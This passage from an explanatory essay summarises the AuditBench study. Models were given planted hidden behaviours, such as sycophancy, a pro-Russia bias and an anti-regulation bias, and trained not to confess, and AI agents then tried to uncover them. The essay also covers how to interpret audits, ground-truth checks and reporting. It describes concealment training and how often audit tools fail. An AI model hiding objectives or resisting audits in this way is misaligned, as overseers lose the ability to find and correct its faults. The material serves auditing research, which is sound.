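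In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They trained some copies on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then trained every copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models in total.

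The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an audit counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool, which ran the model on many openings of ordinary text without the chat format and collected the continuations, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did worse than the best tools that used only its outputs. Steering the activations towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

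The agent sometimes misidentified a model's behavior despite good evidence. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even though summaries of the conversations described it directly. An autoencoder helped the agent identify a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 without it. But the researchers had developed their tools on 12 models that included this one, so the improvement may be smaller on new models.

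How well these results carry over to a real audit depends on whether planted behaviours resemble those that arise by accident in training. The training method alone made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The text-continuation tool worked in 86.6% of audits in the easiest group, possibly because a model trained on documents about its own flaw reproduces such documents when it continues a text. A model whose objective arose from rewards would have no such documents to reproduce.

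Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of the model, so natural problems may be more diffuse and harder to find. Some natural problems could instead be easier to find, since a model with an accidental bias has rarely been trained not to admit it. Nobody knows which group of models with planted problems is most like the next real case.

That uncertainty affects how to interpret an unsuccessful search. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden objective, then searches for one and finds nothing. If the method would find a hidden objective 58% of the time, the chance that the model has one falls to about 15%. If the true detection rate is 22%, as in the hardest group, the chance falls only to 25%.

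A positive finding is harder to interpret. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. The scoring also ignored up to nine wrong guesses in each successful audit, and some of those may have been real quirks that Llama already had. Someone auditing a real model wouldn't know which guess was right. A planted-truth test should include untouched models and count the false alarms.

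### A few true values

An analyst can sometimes get true values with enough effort. For example, engineers can find out whether a backup is intact by restoring it, and a specialist can spend a week checking a proof. The analyst can then compare the recovered variable with these values, a check that doesn't require raters to be independent or planted variables to be realistic.

The number of cases to check depends on the question. If a method is right about 80% of the time, estimating its accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 randomly chosen cases. If a method makes no mistakes in 300 random cases, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. A sample of that size is enough to detect common errors, but it would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

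Far fewer are enough if the analyst knows which explanations compete. In the example with the copies, the formula implies that the copies are right whenever they disagree with the first rater, but the first rater is right in 69% of those cases. Checking three of them would refute the formula's answer with a probability of about 97%. Reaching the same probability with randomly chosen questions would take about 16. The best cases to check are therefore those on which the rival explanations disagree, although an accuracy computed from those cases alone would be misleading.

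Other values become known later without anyone paying to obtain them, as when astronomers observed Neptune or BART opened. These cases are seldom a random sample. For example, engineers learn that a backup is corrupt when they need it, and they may never learn about the backups they don't need. Restoring a small random sample each month would give a less biased estimate of how many are corrupt.

Adding more anchors doesn't help with the cases that nobody can check, unless we assume something that links them to the cases experts can check. Surveys have the same problem with people who don't respond. And if the experts, like the raters, judge a proof by whether it looks correct, their labels will confirm the raters' error.

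Some quantities, such as the "quality" of comments on a poem, exist only as the analyst defines them, so there are no true values to collect. A panel of poets could apply the definition consistently, but their ratings wouldn't show that the definition was right.

### What to report

A reader can judge a recovered variable only if the analyst reports the failed checks along with the successful ones. If a useless estimate has a 20% chance of passing each of eight independent checks, it has an 83% chance of passing at least one. The table shows invented entries for a study of how much credit a reward model gives for compliments.

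| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The quantity, and what would show that the estimate is wrong | The points this reward model adds for compliments. The estimate is wrong if removing them changes scores by a different amount. |
| What the data leave open, and how the analyst settled it | The sign of the probe, set with 25 responses written to flatter. |
| Assumptions that the data couldn't have contradicted | Removing a compliment leaves the quality of the response unchanged. |
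| What the measures have in common | The probe and the AI judge learned from the same labels, so their agreement doesn't count as a check. |
| How far the answer depends on the prior | Between 0.4 and 1.1 points under the priors tried. |
| Forecasts made in advance, with those of rival explanations | Predicted drop without compliments 0.8, actual drop 0.7. An explanation based only on length predicted 0.2. |
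| Results on planted cases, including false alarms | Found in 11 of 20 models trained to reward compliments, and reported in 3 of 20 that weren't. |
| True values, how the analyst chose them, and what they don't cover | 300 random responses in English. None concerned users' private lives, where nobody could check the claims. |
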